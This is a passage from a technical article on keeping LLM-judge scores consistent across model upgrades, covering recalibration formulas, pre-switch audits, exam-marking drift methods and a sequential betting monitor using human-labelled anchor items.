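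| Gemma, 48 proposals | 0.26 stricter | 0.23 stricter | 0.15 stricter |

Packets of real facts narrowed the gap by only 0.06 standard deviations on average, and placebo packets narrowed it more. The small effect therefore came from having a packet in the prompt rather than from its contents.

The result doesn't rule out every difference in knowledge. The packets excluded evaluative statements and covered only about 5% of the problems that reviewers had confirmed. A second kind of packet, called a defect certificate, described 29% of those problems. It narrowed the gap for Qwen but hardly for Gemma. A preregistered repeat with Mistral found no effect, though the interval was wide enough to include a substantial one. Nobody has tried the experiment with facts that an expert chose because they matter to the rating.

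Memory of the published papers is another possible explanation. The new Qwen could name the paper behind 29% of the proposals, and the old one 12%. The shift was somewhat larger for proposals the new Qwen recognised, but those were also older and better rated. The new Qwen was still 0.29 standard deviations more lenient than the old one on proposals from 2026, which came after its training data ended, so memory can't explain most of the shift.

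Zhang and Yang had a separate model compare both versions' written reasons wherever the rating had moved by at least a point. For Qwen, the two versions made essentially the same assessment in 46% of these cases but gave it a different number. For Gemma, this was true in only 19%, and the new version usually cited different defects. No human checked the model's comparisons, but the difference between Qwen and Gemma is consistent with the rankings, which changed more for Gemma.

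### Why one formula could not convert the scores

The obvious repair after an upgrade is a formula that converts old scores into new ones:

new score ≈ γ × old score + δ

Zhang and Yang fitted γ and δ on 24 anchors. Their preregistered test required the formula to remove at least two-thirds of the average gap on other proposals, and the formula failed for both Qwen and Gemma. For Qwen, the fitted values were γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.894, which turn an old 6 into 6.6. The formula overcorrected, changing a gap of 0.18 standard deviations into one of 0.20 in the opposite direction.

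For Gemma, the fitted slope was 2.5 and the intercept was −11.67. This converts an old 6 to 3.3 and an old 8 to 8.3, and the gap on other proposals grew from 0.06 to 0.74. Old Gemma had scored every anchor between 6 and 8, so the scores varied too little to estimate the slope reliably.

Using more typical training items fixed part of the problem. When trained on 80 proposals drawn at random from the pool, the formula removed a median of 81% of Qwen's average gap but only 25% of Gemma's. Individual scores hardly improved. Even fitting a line to the whole pool only reduced the standard deviation of the individual differences from 1.14 to 1.06 for Qwen and from 1.33 to 1.29 for Gemma.

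Qwen's differences are mostly repeat noise, which no formula can predict, although Zhang and Yang treat both results as signs of reordering. When the judges scored the pool a second time, the differences between old and new Qwen on individual proposals correlated at only 0.25 with those from the first pass. Gemma's differences correlated at 0.81, so its new version had consistently changed how it scored particular proposals, and the formula could not reproduce those changes.

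Any line with a slope above 1 can lower the scores of weak proposals and raise those of strong ones, and the line the researchers fitted for Gemma does so. They are therefore wrong to argue that no formula of this kind could. The better evidence against the formula is the large, repeatable spread it leaves unexplained.

### Straight lines, steps and percentiles

Isotonic regression converts scores more flexibly, using the best-fitting curve that never falls as the old score rises. Suppose anchors with old scores of 5, 6, 7 and 8 average 4, 5.5, 5 and 7 under the new judge. The middle two averages are out of order, so the method replaces both with their combined average. If each old score has the same number of anchors, the converted scores are 4, 5.25, 5.25 and 7. The conversion can create ties but never reverses the order of two items.

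Converting scores can also squeeze them together. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used isotonic regression to match a panel of AI judges to expert doctors. The AI panel had been stricter than the doctors, so the conversion raised all its scores. The scale still ended at 5, which left less room between good diagnoses and very good ones.

The first two columns of the table give each method's average error in predicting the new judge's ratings from the old judge's, using 40 anchors. The last column gives the typical error (root mean square, in points out of 1000) when Sunkavalli corrected essay judges to match human marks, using 100 essays.

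| Conversion | Qwen upgrade | Gemma upgrade | Essay judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 1.01 | 191 |
| Same shift for every item | 0.87 | 1.20 | 160 |
| Straight line | 0.81 | 1.20 | 154 |
| Isotonic | 0.85 | 1.37 | – |
| Matching percentiles | 0.87 | 1.33 | 178 |

Flexible methods did worse than a straight line in all three columns, probably because they fitted noise in a small set of anchors. For Gemma, every conversion was worse than leaving the scores unchanged. Flexible methods can do better than linear ones when there are more anchors. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a linear correction with a neural network that can reshape the whole distribution of scores. With 100 anchors, the linear correction gave a better distribution and the same error on individual items, but with 1,500 the neural network did better on every measure.

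### The audit before the switch

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of roughly 200 calls, enough to score 48 anchors about twice with each version. It addresses three questions in a fixed order.

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Can the new judge still tell items apart? | More than half of its scores are the same, or separation is below 0.30 | Withhold it |
| Has the order changed? | The versions agree with each other less than each agrees with itself | Rescore everything, or keep the old judge |
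| Has the level moved? | More than 10% of items change sides of the cut-off | Recalibrate on the anchors |

The order matters because recalibration can repair neither tied scores nor a changed ranking.

The first check uses both separation and the share of identical scores because separation is unreliable for a collapsed judge. Mistral 3.2's separation of 0.24 was so close to the limit that only 51% of resampled anchor sets would have flagged it, but its 90% share of identical scores on the anchors was well past the limit. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 24 anchors are enough for a working judge if the anchors include both clean and flawed items. When they drew eight anchors at random, they could not calculate separation for 62% of the draws.

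Taken literally, the second check would have stopped every upgrade for which Zhang and Yang measured repeat noise, including Qwen's, which they classify as mainly an origin shift. To be usable, the check should stop an upgrade only when agreement drops by at least a set amount. A team might accept Qwen's drop in τ from about 0.69 to 0.61. Gemma's drop was larger, from an average of 0.76 to 0.51.

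Rescoring everything may cost too much. Zhang and Yang simulated a team that wants the top 30% by the new judge's scores but can rescore only some proposals. For Qwen, converting the remaining old scores with isotonic regression raised the overlap with the correct list from 78% to 83%. Rescoring 80 to 150 proposals and combining the new scores with a statistical estimate for the rest raised the overlap to 90–94%.

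A team concerned only about the average can use a smaller test. Sunkavalli had both versions score the same 20 essays and compared the marks essay by essay. This detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point Opus shift took about 100 essays, so the size of the test depends on the smallest change that would matter to the team.

Switching to another company's model needs at least as much care. Zhang and Yang compared pairs of judges from different families and found average gaps of up to 1.6 standard deviations and changes of 40–77% in the top 30%.

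### A later test on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5

Zhang and Yang set the audit's thresholds by convention but wrote them down only after they had data from the three upgrades. Any cut-off between 2% and 12% would have led to the same actions on those upgrades, so choosing 10% made no difference there. Three upgrades can't show that 10% works elsewhere, so they froze the thresholds and tested them on dated versions of two OpenAI models.

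GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4. Its average score on the anchors was 5.25, down from 5.96, a shift of 0.45 standard deviations. Separation stayed high at 3.11. With an acceptance cut-off of 6, the two versions disagreed on six of the 48 anchors, or 12.5%, so the new version needed recalibration under the audit's 10% limit. With four or fewer disagreements, it would have passed unchanged.

The test applied only the limits for separation and the cut-off. The ranking check would have led to rescoring instead, because τ between the two versions was 0.85, slightly below the 0.89 and 0.92 found when each version was compared with itself.

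The researchers then had both models score the 220 proposals in the pool. Scores shifted by 0.73 standard deviations between versions, and the two versions disagreed about whether to accept 33% of the proposals. Converting the old scores with isotonic regression, fitted on the anchors, cut the disagreement to 19%. Some of what remained is probably noise between repeated runs, since GPT-5.5's top-30% list changed by 18% between two passes.

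The drop from 33% to 19% is encouraging, but Zhang and Yang calculated it after looking at the results. Isotonic conversion could not have improved their preregistered measure, the overlap between top-30% lists, because it keeps the old order. Converted scores could also agree with the new version's and still be inaccurate. If the old standard was the right one, the team should use the anchors to find which GPT-5.5 score corresponds to an old 6 and move the pass mark there.

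The shift measured on the anchors was larger than the shift on the pool for Gemma (0.30 compared with 0.11) and smaller for GPT. An audit can detect a change, but a result near a threshold needs checking on a larger, more typical sample.

The researchers also tested a move from DeepSeek's cheaper V4 Flash to the more capable V4 Pro. Pro was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient on the anchors, and the two versions disagreed on 16.7% of acceptances. The audit again indicated that recalibration was needed, but the researchers did not check this result on the pool. Across the five pairs in the study, the new judge was stricter on the anchors in two and more lenient in three.

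### When accuracy hardly changes

Many judges choose the better of two answers instead of giving ratings. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested whether upgrades make these choices more accurate. The judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters and four successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7. Three of the four datasets used paired answers, and the fourth used a three-level label for single answers.

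Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring models, only two showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. Both were for the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, which raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7% and also raised it on a sample of public chatbot comparisons. On another dataset, PandaLM, the 32-billion-parameter judge was no better than the smallest one. Neighbouring MiniMax releases never differed by more than 2.2 percentage points on the paired datasets.

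Two releases of a judge can have similar accuracy but give different verdicts on the same items. The statistical test that Yang and colleagues used compares the number of verdicts an upgrade corrected with the number it made wrong, so it can't detect changes when those numbers are about equal. In Zhang and Yang's Gemma result, some of the changed verdicts were improvements, and rejecting every change would have rejected those too.

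### Judges trained on older models' answers

Some teams train their own judge, which can become outdated even if nobody changes it, because the models it evaluates improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on pairs of answers from either an older, weaker group of models or a newer, stronger group. Each pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model. A judge earned credit only if it picked the right answer both times when shown the pair in each order, so random guessing would score 25%.

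The table gives results on olympiad-style maths questions that were not in the judges' training data. The judge is Mistral-Small 24B, trained with direct preference optimisation on pairs of correct and incorrect verdicts.

| Training | Older models' answers | Newer models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| No judge training | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| Older answers | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Newer answers | 66.3% | 69.7% |
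| Older answers, then newer | 66.8% | 66.1% |

The judge's accuracy fell from 68.6% to 65.4% on newer answers, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign that it was not ready for them. But the untrained model's accuracy also fell, by 2.7 points, so newer models' mistakes may be harder to spot. Across all nine combinations of model and training method, the average drop was 3.6 points, compared with 3.5 for the three untrained models.

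The comparison between training sets is better evidence that judges go out of date. Judges trained on newer answers scored higher on newer answers than judges trained on older ones in all nine combinations, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The new judges were also fairly backward compatible, scoring between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than the old judges on older answers. A team with similar judges could therefore replace the old one without losing much accuracy on its existing tasks, but it would still need to check any rating cut-offs, because the study did not measure ratings.

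Continuing to train the old judge on newer answers seems to take less compute than training a new one. The paper describes the result as nearly matching a judge trained only on newer answers, but its accuracy figures show a gap of about 4 points for all three models. The extra training lasted one pass through the data instead of three, so a longer run might do better.

Familiar questions affected scores more than new answers did. The 24-billion-parameter judge trained on newer answers scored 79.1% on fresh answers to questions from its training data, but 69.7% on new questions. Anchors that share questions with a judge's training data would therefore make the judge look better than it is.

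### Human raters over a few weeks

New judges are usually compared with human judgement, which also varies. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. Each set included one human-written idea that, unknown to the researchers, appeared both times.

The repeated idea's average rating rose by 0.44 on a scale of 0 to 10, but the 95% interval, −0.12 to 1.01, includes zero. Individual ratings changed more than the average did, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59 between the two occasions. The researchers gave criteria such as originality and clarity about the same weight both times. If their standards changed at all, the change looked more like Qwen's shift than Gemma's reordering.

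Between the two occasions, Zhang and colleagues adjusted an AI system to fit the first ratings, and its new ideas then scored 0.29 points higher. Subtracting each person's change in rating for the repeated idea turned this gain into a loss of 0.16 points. With only one repeated idea per person, this result was uncertain (interval −0.77 to 0.45), so the adjustment may still have helped.

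## Monitoring a deployed judge with human-labelled anchors

A team can audit a judge before an upgrade only if it knows the upgrade is coming. Many judges run on a provider's servers, and the provider can change the model without telling users. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that an unannounced update to GPT-4o reversed the result of a replication, though the sample size was only eight.

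The team then can't tell whether the product or the judge caused the dashboard average to fall, and Li points out that a wrong guess does harm either way. The team might roll back a healthy product, or dismiss the alarm as a quirk of the judge and ship a real fault.

Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe a judge at Netflix that passes or fails short explanations of why the service recommends a title. They treat a lasting fall in the first-draft pass rate as a sign that the model writing the explanations has got worse. The pass rate would also fall if the judge became stricter, so telling the two causes apart requires a separate check on the judge.

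### Re-marking old exam answers

Exam boards face the same problem with human examiners. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests US school pupils and compares results between years. The comparison is valid only if new examiners mark as the old ones did, so examiners re-mark a pool of answers from an earlier assessment.

The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs the assessment, expects the old and new marks to agree about as often as two examiners did in the earlier year. On a complex six-point writing question, 60% exact agreement is acceptable. Supervisors can also run a t-test, described in NCES's *t statistics*, to flag questions that examiners marked differently in different years.

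*Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) shows that the usual t-test can find a change where none exists. In an example adapted from the paper, marking is so noisy that half of all re-marked answers get a 1 and half get a 2, whatever their original mark. The test result then depends entirely on which 100 old answers the examiners re-mark.

| Old marks in the sample | Old average | New average | Apparent change |
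|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ones, 50 twos | 1.5 | 1.5 | None |
| 10 ones, 90 twos | 1.9 | 1.5 | Stricter |
| 80 ones, 20 twos | 1.2 | 1.5 | More lenient |

This is regression to the mean. Some answers with high marks were lucky the first time, and that luck doesn't repeat when they are marked again. If the sample has the same mix of marks as the original exam, good and bad luck cancel out. But exam boards often include extra answers with rare marks, because they need enough of them to see where examiners are misapplying the marking guide. In the ETS researchers' simulations, the t-test kept false alarms under control when the sample matched the original mix, but produced far too many when the sample had equal numbers of each mark.

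Their correction uses second marks from the first year, which a different examiner gave before anything could have changed. Among answers whose first mark was k, it compares the average second mark from that year, x̄ₖ, with the average new mark, ȳₖ. It then combines the comparisons:

E = Σ wₖ(x̄ₖ − ȳₖ) / √(Σ wₖ² sₖ²)

Here wₖ reflects how common a first mark of k was, and sₖ is the standard error of the difference. Chance error in the first mark affects both averages equally, so it cancels. This version raised false alarms in about 2% of simulations where marking had not changed, for every kind of sample, and detected 79% of real changes on average.

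Donoghue and Sgammato note that the same issues arise when one automated scoring engine replaces another. If a team picks twenty anchors at each score the old judge gave, repeat noise alone will pull the new scores towards the middle. To correct for this, the team needs a second set of scores from the old judge, collected while that judge is still available.

### The gap between judge and human

Li's monitor checks the judge continuously while the product runs. A cheap judge scores every live item, and a stronger, more expensive judge scores a sample. The main process combines these scores to look for drops in product quality, treating the strong judge as correct. A separate process checks the strong judge against a fixed set of anchors. For every five live items, the strong judge re-scores one randomly chosen anchor.

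With the judge's score y and the human label h both on a scale from 0 to 1, the rescaled gap is

g = (y − h + 1) / 2

If the judge gives 0.85 and the human label is 0.75, the gap is 0.55. A gap of 0.5 means the two scores agree, and the formula keeps every gap between 0 and 1. The baseline q₀ is the original judge's average gap over the whole anchor set. A judge that was always a little generous has a baseline above 0.5, and the monitor tests only for departures from that baseline.

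Product changes can't affect the anchors, so an alarm on them indicates that the judge has changed, apart from a small, controlled chance of a false alarm. The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence that the judge is stable, because a small change may take a long time to detect.

### Betting that the judge has changed

The monitor measures evidence as the winnings of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the judge has become more lenient. After each re-score, the gambler's money is multiplied by

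1 + λ(g − q₀)

where λ is the size of the bet. Another gambler bets on a stricter judge and uses q₀ − g instead. The bet can depend only on earlier gaps, and it can't be so large that one unlucky result would leave the gambler in debt. For the lenient bet, the limit is 1/q₀, or 2 if the baseline is 0.50.

If the judge hasn't changed, the average gap equals q₀ and the average multiplier is exactly 1, so no betting strategy produces an expected profit. Choosing when to stop doesn't produce one either. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) states this second result, called the optional stopping theorem, for processes of this kind.

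This limits how often an unchanged judge can cause an alarm. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 40. The expected amount is still at most 1, and the gambler never has less than 0. If the chance of reaching 40 were greater than 1 in 40, those wins alone would push the average above 1. So the chance of reaching 40 is at most 1 in 40, however long the game lasts. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville called the theorem of gamblers' ruin (*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference*, 2022).

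A team can therefore check the evidence after every re-score without raising the false-alarm rate. Repeated checks with an ordinary significance test can raise that rate, because p-values require a sample size fixed in advance (*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, 2026).

Li runs two gamblers for each of R criteria, such as helpfulness and verbosity, which makes 2R chances of a false alarm. To keep the total chance below α, each gambler gets a share of α/2R, and the monitor raises an alarm when any of them reaches

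2R / α

### From a small gap to an alarm

An idealised case has one criterion, α = 0.05 and a baseline of 0.50. The threshold is 2 / 0.05 = 40. If the judge becomes more lenient by 0.10 on the 0-to-1 scale, every gap becomes 0.55. With a bet of 1.5, each re-score then multiplies the evidence by 1 + 1.5 × 0.05 = 1.075.

| Re-scores | Live items | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 100 | 4.2 |
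| 40 | 200 | 18.0 |
| 51 | 255 | 39.98 |
| 52 | 260 | 43.0 |

The alarm comes after 52 re-scores, or 260 live items.

Real gaps vary from anchor to anchor, which delays the alarm. Suppose half the gaps are 0.75 and half are 0.35, so the average is still 0.55. The multipliers are then 1.375 and 0.775. Two re-scores, one with each gap, multiply the evidence by only 1.066, compared with 1.156 before, and the alarm takes about 116 re-scores, or 580 live items.

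The best bet isn't known in advance, so Li sets it to roughly the average past deviation from the baseline divided by the average squared deviation. The bet therefore grows when the gaps move consistently in one direction. It could grow too slowly after a long quiet period if those averages cover the whole history. In the noisy example, after 10,000 re-scores without a change, the bet would still be at about 1% of its best value 100 re-scores after the change. Using only recent gaps would help, and the guarantee would still hold because the bet would still depend only on the past. Li's experiments don't test a long quiet period, since the judge always changes at item 300 of 1,200.

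### Deciding between product and judge

When the main process raises an alarm, a stricter judge could be the cause, so the team waits to see whether the anchors raise one too. Li calls this wait a guard window, W, and measures it in live items. Suppose W is 300 and the main alarm comes at item 700. If the anchors raise an alarm at any point up to item 1,000, the team attributes the main alarm to the judge. Otherwise, the team concludes that the product changed.

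The anchor process has to detect judge changes about as quickly as the main process does. A stricter judge lowers the scores of live items as well as anchors, and a main process that samples many live items can raise its alarm first. In one test with a guard window of 50 items, the share of judge changes wrongly blamed on the product rose from 3% to 33% when the main process used the strong judge more often. More intensive product monitoring can therefore cause more of these errors unless the team also re-scores anchors more often or waits longer before deciding the cause.

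If the product and the judge change together, the rule returns "judge". Li chose this because the main alarm is untrustworthy when the judge has changed. But a "judge" result doesn't rule out a change in the product, so the team has to check the product again once the judge has a new baseline.

### Results for a new version and a stricter prompt

Li tested the monitor on human-rated chat answers from HelpSteer2 and on summaries from the TL;DR dataset, with 1,498 items in each. The strong judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro. 200 items served as anchors, and each run drew 1,200 live items. The false-alarm limit α was 0.1 for each process.

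One test replaced the judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through. The new judge was more lenient by 0.02 to 0.07 on four of the five HelpSteer2 criteria. The anchors detected the change in all 60 HelpSteer2 runs, typically about 500 items after it happened, and in 50 of 60 runs on the summaries. In a separate comparison, Li gives the HelpSteer2 detection rate as 97%, probably because two of the 60 alarms came before the change.

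No run produced a false alarm about the product when the judge version changed, but this is little evidence that the guard window works, because the main process detects only falls in quality and the more lenient new version raises scores. The 60 runs also sample the same scored answers, so they measure only how reliably the method catches this particular version change.

The harder test kept the same model but used a stricter prompt telling it to choose the lower score when undecided between two. This lowered most scores enough to trigger the main process. In half of the 120 runs, the product also got worse, but "judge" still counted as the correct verdict.

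| Guard window (items) | Correct verdicts, chat answers | Correct verdicts, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| 150 | 102 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
| 300 | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

The monitor did better on the summaries because the stricter prompt lowered their scores more, which triggered the anchor alarm sooner. It was less reliable when only the product got worse. On the chat answers, it identified 41 of 60 regressions, missed 17 and wrongly attributed two to the judge. On the summaries, it identified 56.

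When Li re-scored less often, using 50 anchors and one re-score per 20 live items, the monitor detected the version change in only 7% of runs on each dataset. Li changed the number of anchors and the re-scoring rate together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but the rate probably matters more. At that rate, the 900 items after the change include only 45 re-scores, fewer than the 52 in the idealised example, where the shift was larger and had no noise.

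### Repeated significance tests

Li compared the betting method with a rolling z-test, which Li describes as the usual industry practice. After every re-score, the z-test checks whether the recent average gap differs from the baseline at the 5% level. It raised a false alarm on 75% of unchanged HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of unchanged summary streams. The test runs about 240 times on a stream of 1,200 items, and each run can raise a false alarm, though the runs overlap because neighbouring windows share most of their data. The betting method raised false alarms on 3% of streams.

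When the z-test caught the new version, it was faster, with a typical delay of 130 items instead of 498. A better comparison is the Page–Hinkley test, a classical method that adds up deviations from a baseline. Li set its threshold using 60 unchanged streams to keep false alarms rare. With that threshold, the test caught the new version in only 8% of HelpSteer2 runs and 40% of summary runs.

The betting method's low false-alarm rate may be somewhat optimistic because the experiments reused stored scores. An unchanged judge therefore always gave an anchor the same score, which made the baseline exact. A live judge's scores vary when it scores the same anchor again, so a baseline from a single pass is slightly off. That error can slowly add to the method's evidence of a change, and over months of monitoring it could cause an alarm even though the judge hasn't changed. Scoring every anchor several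 times before monitoring starts would make the baseline more accurate.

### What the monitoring costs

The main configuration cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every live item. The cheap judge accounted for 12.5 percentage points, the strong judge's sample of live items for about 30 and the anchors for 20. A guard window of 300 items raised the total to 68–71% on HelpSteer2. At Li's prices, a strong judgement costs $0.00156, so the anchors add about 31 cents per 1,000 live items.

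A cheaper setup cost 21% but missed most product regressions. These figures exclude the cost of human labels, which came with the public datasets. A team that pays experts to label 200 of its own items on several criteria could easily spend more on labels than on months of re-scoring.

### Old labels and new kinds of cases

Human labels can go out of date. If a company used to like long answers but now considers them a fault, a judge that correctly follows the new policy would trigger an anchor alarm, while one that still follows the old policy would not. Li recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time. The exam research suggests labelling some of the old items under both the old and the new instructions, since the new labellers may also mark differently from their predecessors.

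Netflix labels new items instead. Each week during the online tests, at least three people checked each of about 300 explanations, with extra weight on newer titles. The majority verdict served as the reference. For each measure of agreement with that verdict, the judge had to meet

judge's score ≥ raters' average score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

This lowers the agreement rate required of the judge when the items are hard and people disagree, and also when one rater is careless. If three raters agree with the majority on 90%, 92% and 94% of items, the judge needs 88%. If they agree on 80%, 92% and 98%, it needs only about 72%. The judge met the requirement every week of a five-week test, so the alarm has not yet been tested on a real change.

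An unchanged judge may do worse on new kinds of cases, which a fresh sample can reveal but frozen anchors can't. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) simulated this with conversations from online shops, scored from 1 to 5. They repeatedly improved the judge's prompt using human scores for recent conversations, then abruptly changed the mix of conversations. With GPT-5.4-nano as the judge and one method of rewriting the rubric, the typical error rose from 0.38 to 0.67 points on one type of stream.

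The tuning itself seems to have caused much of that rise. The reported improvements over the original prompt imply that its error fell from about 0.83 to 0.62 over the same period. The tuned prompt had a large advantage on the earlier conversations but lost it on the later ones. Further tuning on the new conversations eventually brought its error down to 0.48. The experiment assumed that human scores arrived immediately, which would rarely be true in practice.

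Frozen anchors and fresh labels work best together. If the judge agrees with people less often on fresh items while the anchor gap stays the same, the likely causes are new kinds of cases or a change in the people labelling them.

### Anchors in the judge's training data

Li's anchors come from public datasets, so developers can train a new judge on both the items and their human labels. Li kept the anchors out of the monitor's own calibration, but that doesn't prevent this. A judge that has learned the labels could keep matching the human scores on the anchors even if it has become much stricter on new answers. Singh and colleagues' judge had a milder form of the problem, since it was more accurate on familiar questions.

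Keeping the anchors private reduces the risk that the judge will memorise them. The judge needs only the items, so the team never has to send the labels to the provider. A judge that has memorised the anchors should agree with people more closely on them than on freshly labelled items of the same kind, so comparing the two would give some warning of a leak.

### Coverage of scores and topics

A judge that becomes more lenient can't raise a score that is already at the maximum. Suppose a judge raises every score below the maximum by 0.25, and 80 of 200 anchors have full marks. The average rises by only 0.15, so the alarm takes longer to trigger. If nearly all the anchors are excellent, the monitor may miss the change completely, though it could still detect a stricter judge.

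In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss of information with a different kind of anchor, a fixed language model whose answers a judge compares with those of every other model. The strongest of their 22 models, o3, beat all the others on about 500 of 750 prompts, so those prompts could not help rank the others. With o3 as the anchor, the ranking had a Kendall's τ of 0.82 with the ranking from comparing every pair of models, against 0.96 with the mid-level Gemma 3 27B.

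Their advice to choose a mediocre opponent doesn't apply to human-labelled items. In the six-answer example, telling the three new judges apart required anchors at different scores, so human-labelled anchors should cover the whole scale, with extra items near any pass mark.

The anchors should also cover the product's topics. Li's anchor process combines all topics, so if a judge becomes stricter by 0.25 only on coding answers, and these make up a tenth of the anchors, the average falls by just 0.025. Li saw the same dilution in the main process, where a version that combined all topics never detected a mild fault in one of them. Running a separate anchor process for each topic would fix this, but each process would get fewer re-scores and need a higher threshold.

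### Changes that leave the average gap alone

A judge can change many individual scores with little effect on the average. In the version change Li reports, the average correctness score on HelpSteer2 fell by 0.008, but the two versions gave the same score to only 70% of items. The monitor detected the change because scores on other criteria shifted, so a team that rated only correctness would probably have missed it.

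Loss of resolution can go undetected in the same way. If two anchors have human labels of 0.25 and 0.75, and a judge that used to match both now gives each 0.5, the errors are +0.25 and −0.25. The average gap stays at 0, but the average squared error rises from 0 to 0.0625. Squared errors also lie between 0 and 1, so a team could bet on them with the same guarantee and no extra judge calls. Doubling the number of gamblers doubles the threshold, which in the idealised example delays the alarm only from 52 re-scores to 61. Keeping every anchor's individual scores would also let the team check whether the judge ranks the anchors differently, using the variation between the old judge's repeat scores as the baseline.

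A judge whose scores stay close to the human labels on individual items may still not be judging quality. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), a simple predictor that used only the surface form of the answers reproduced 55–67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. The seven judges in the study scored 0.945 on keeping their verdicts when an edit left the relevant quality unchanged, but only 0.319 on changing them when an edit affected it. A team can test for this by including pairs of anchors, each made up of an intact answer and a copy with a small but real error, and checking that the judge still scores the intact answer higher.
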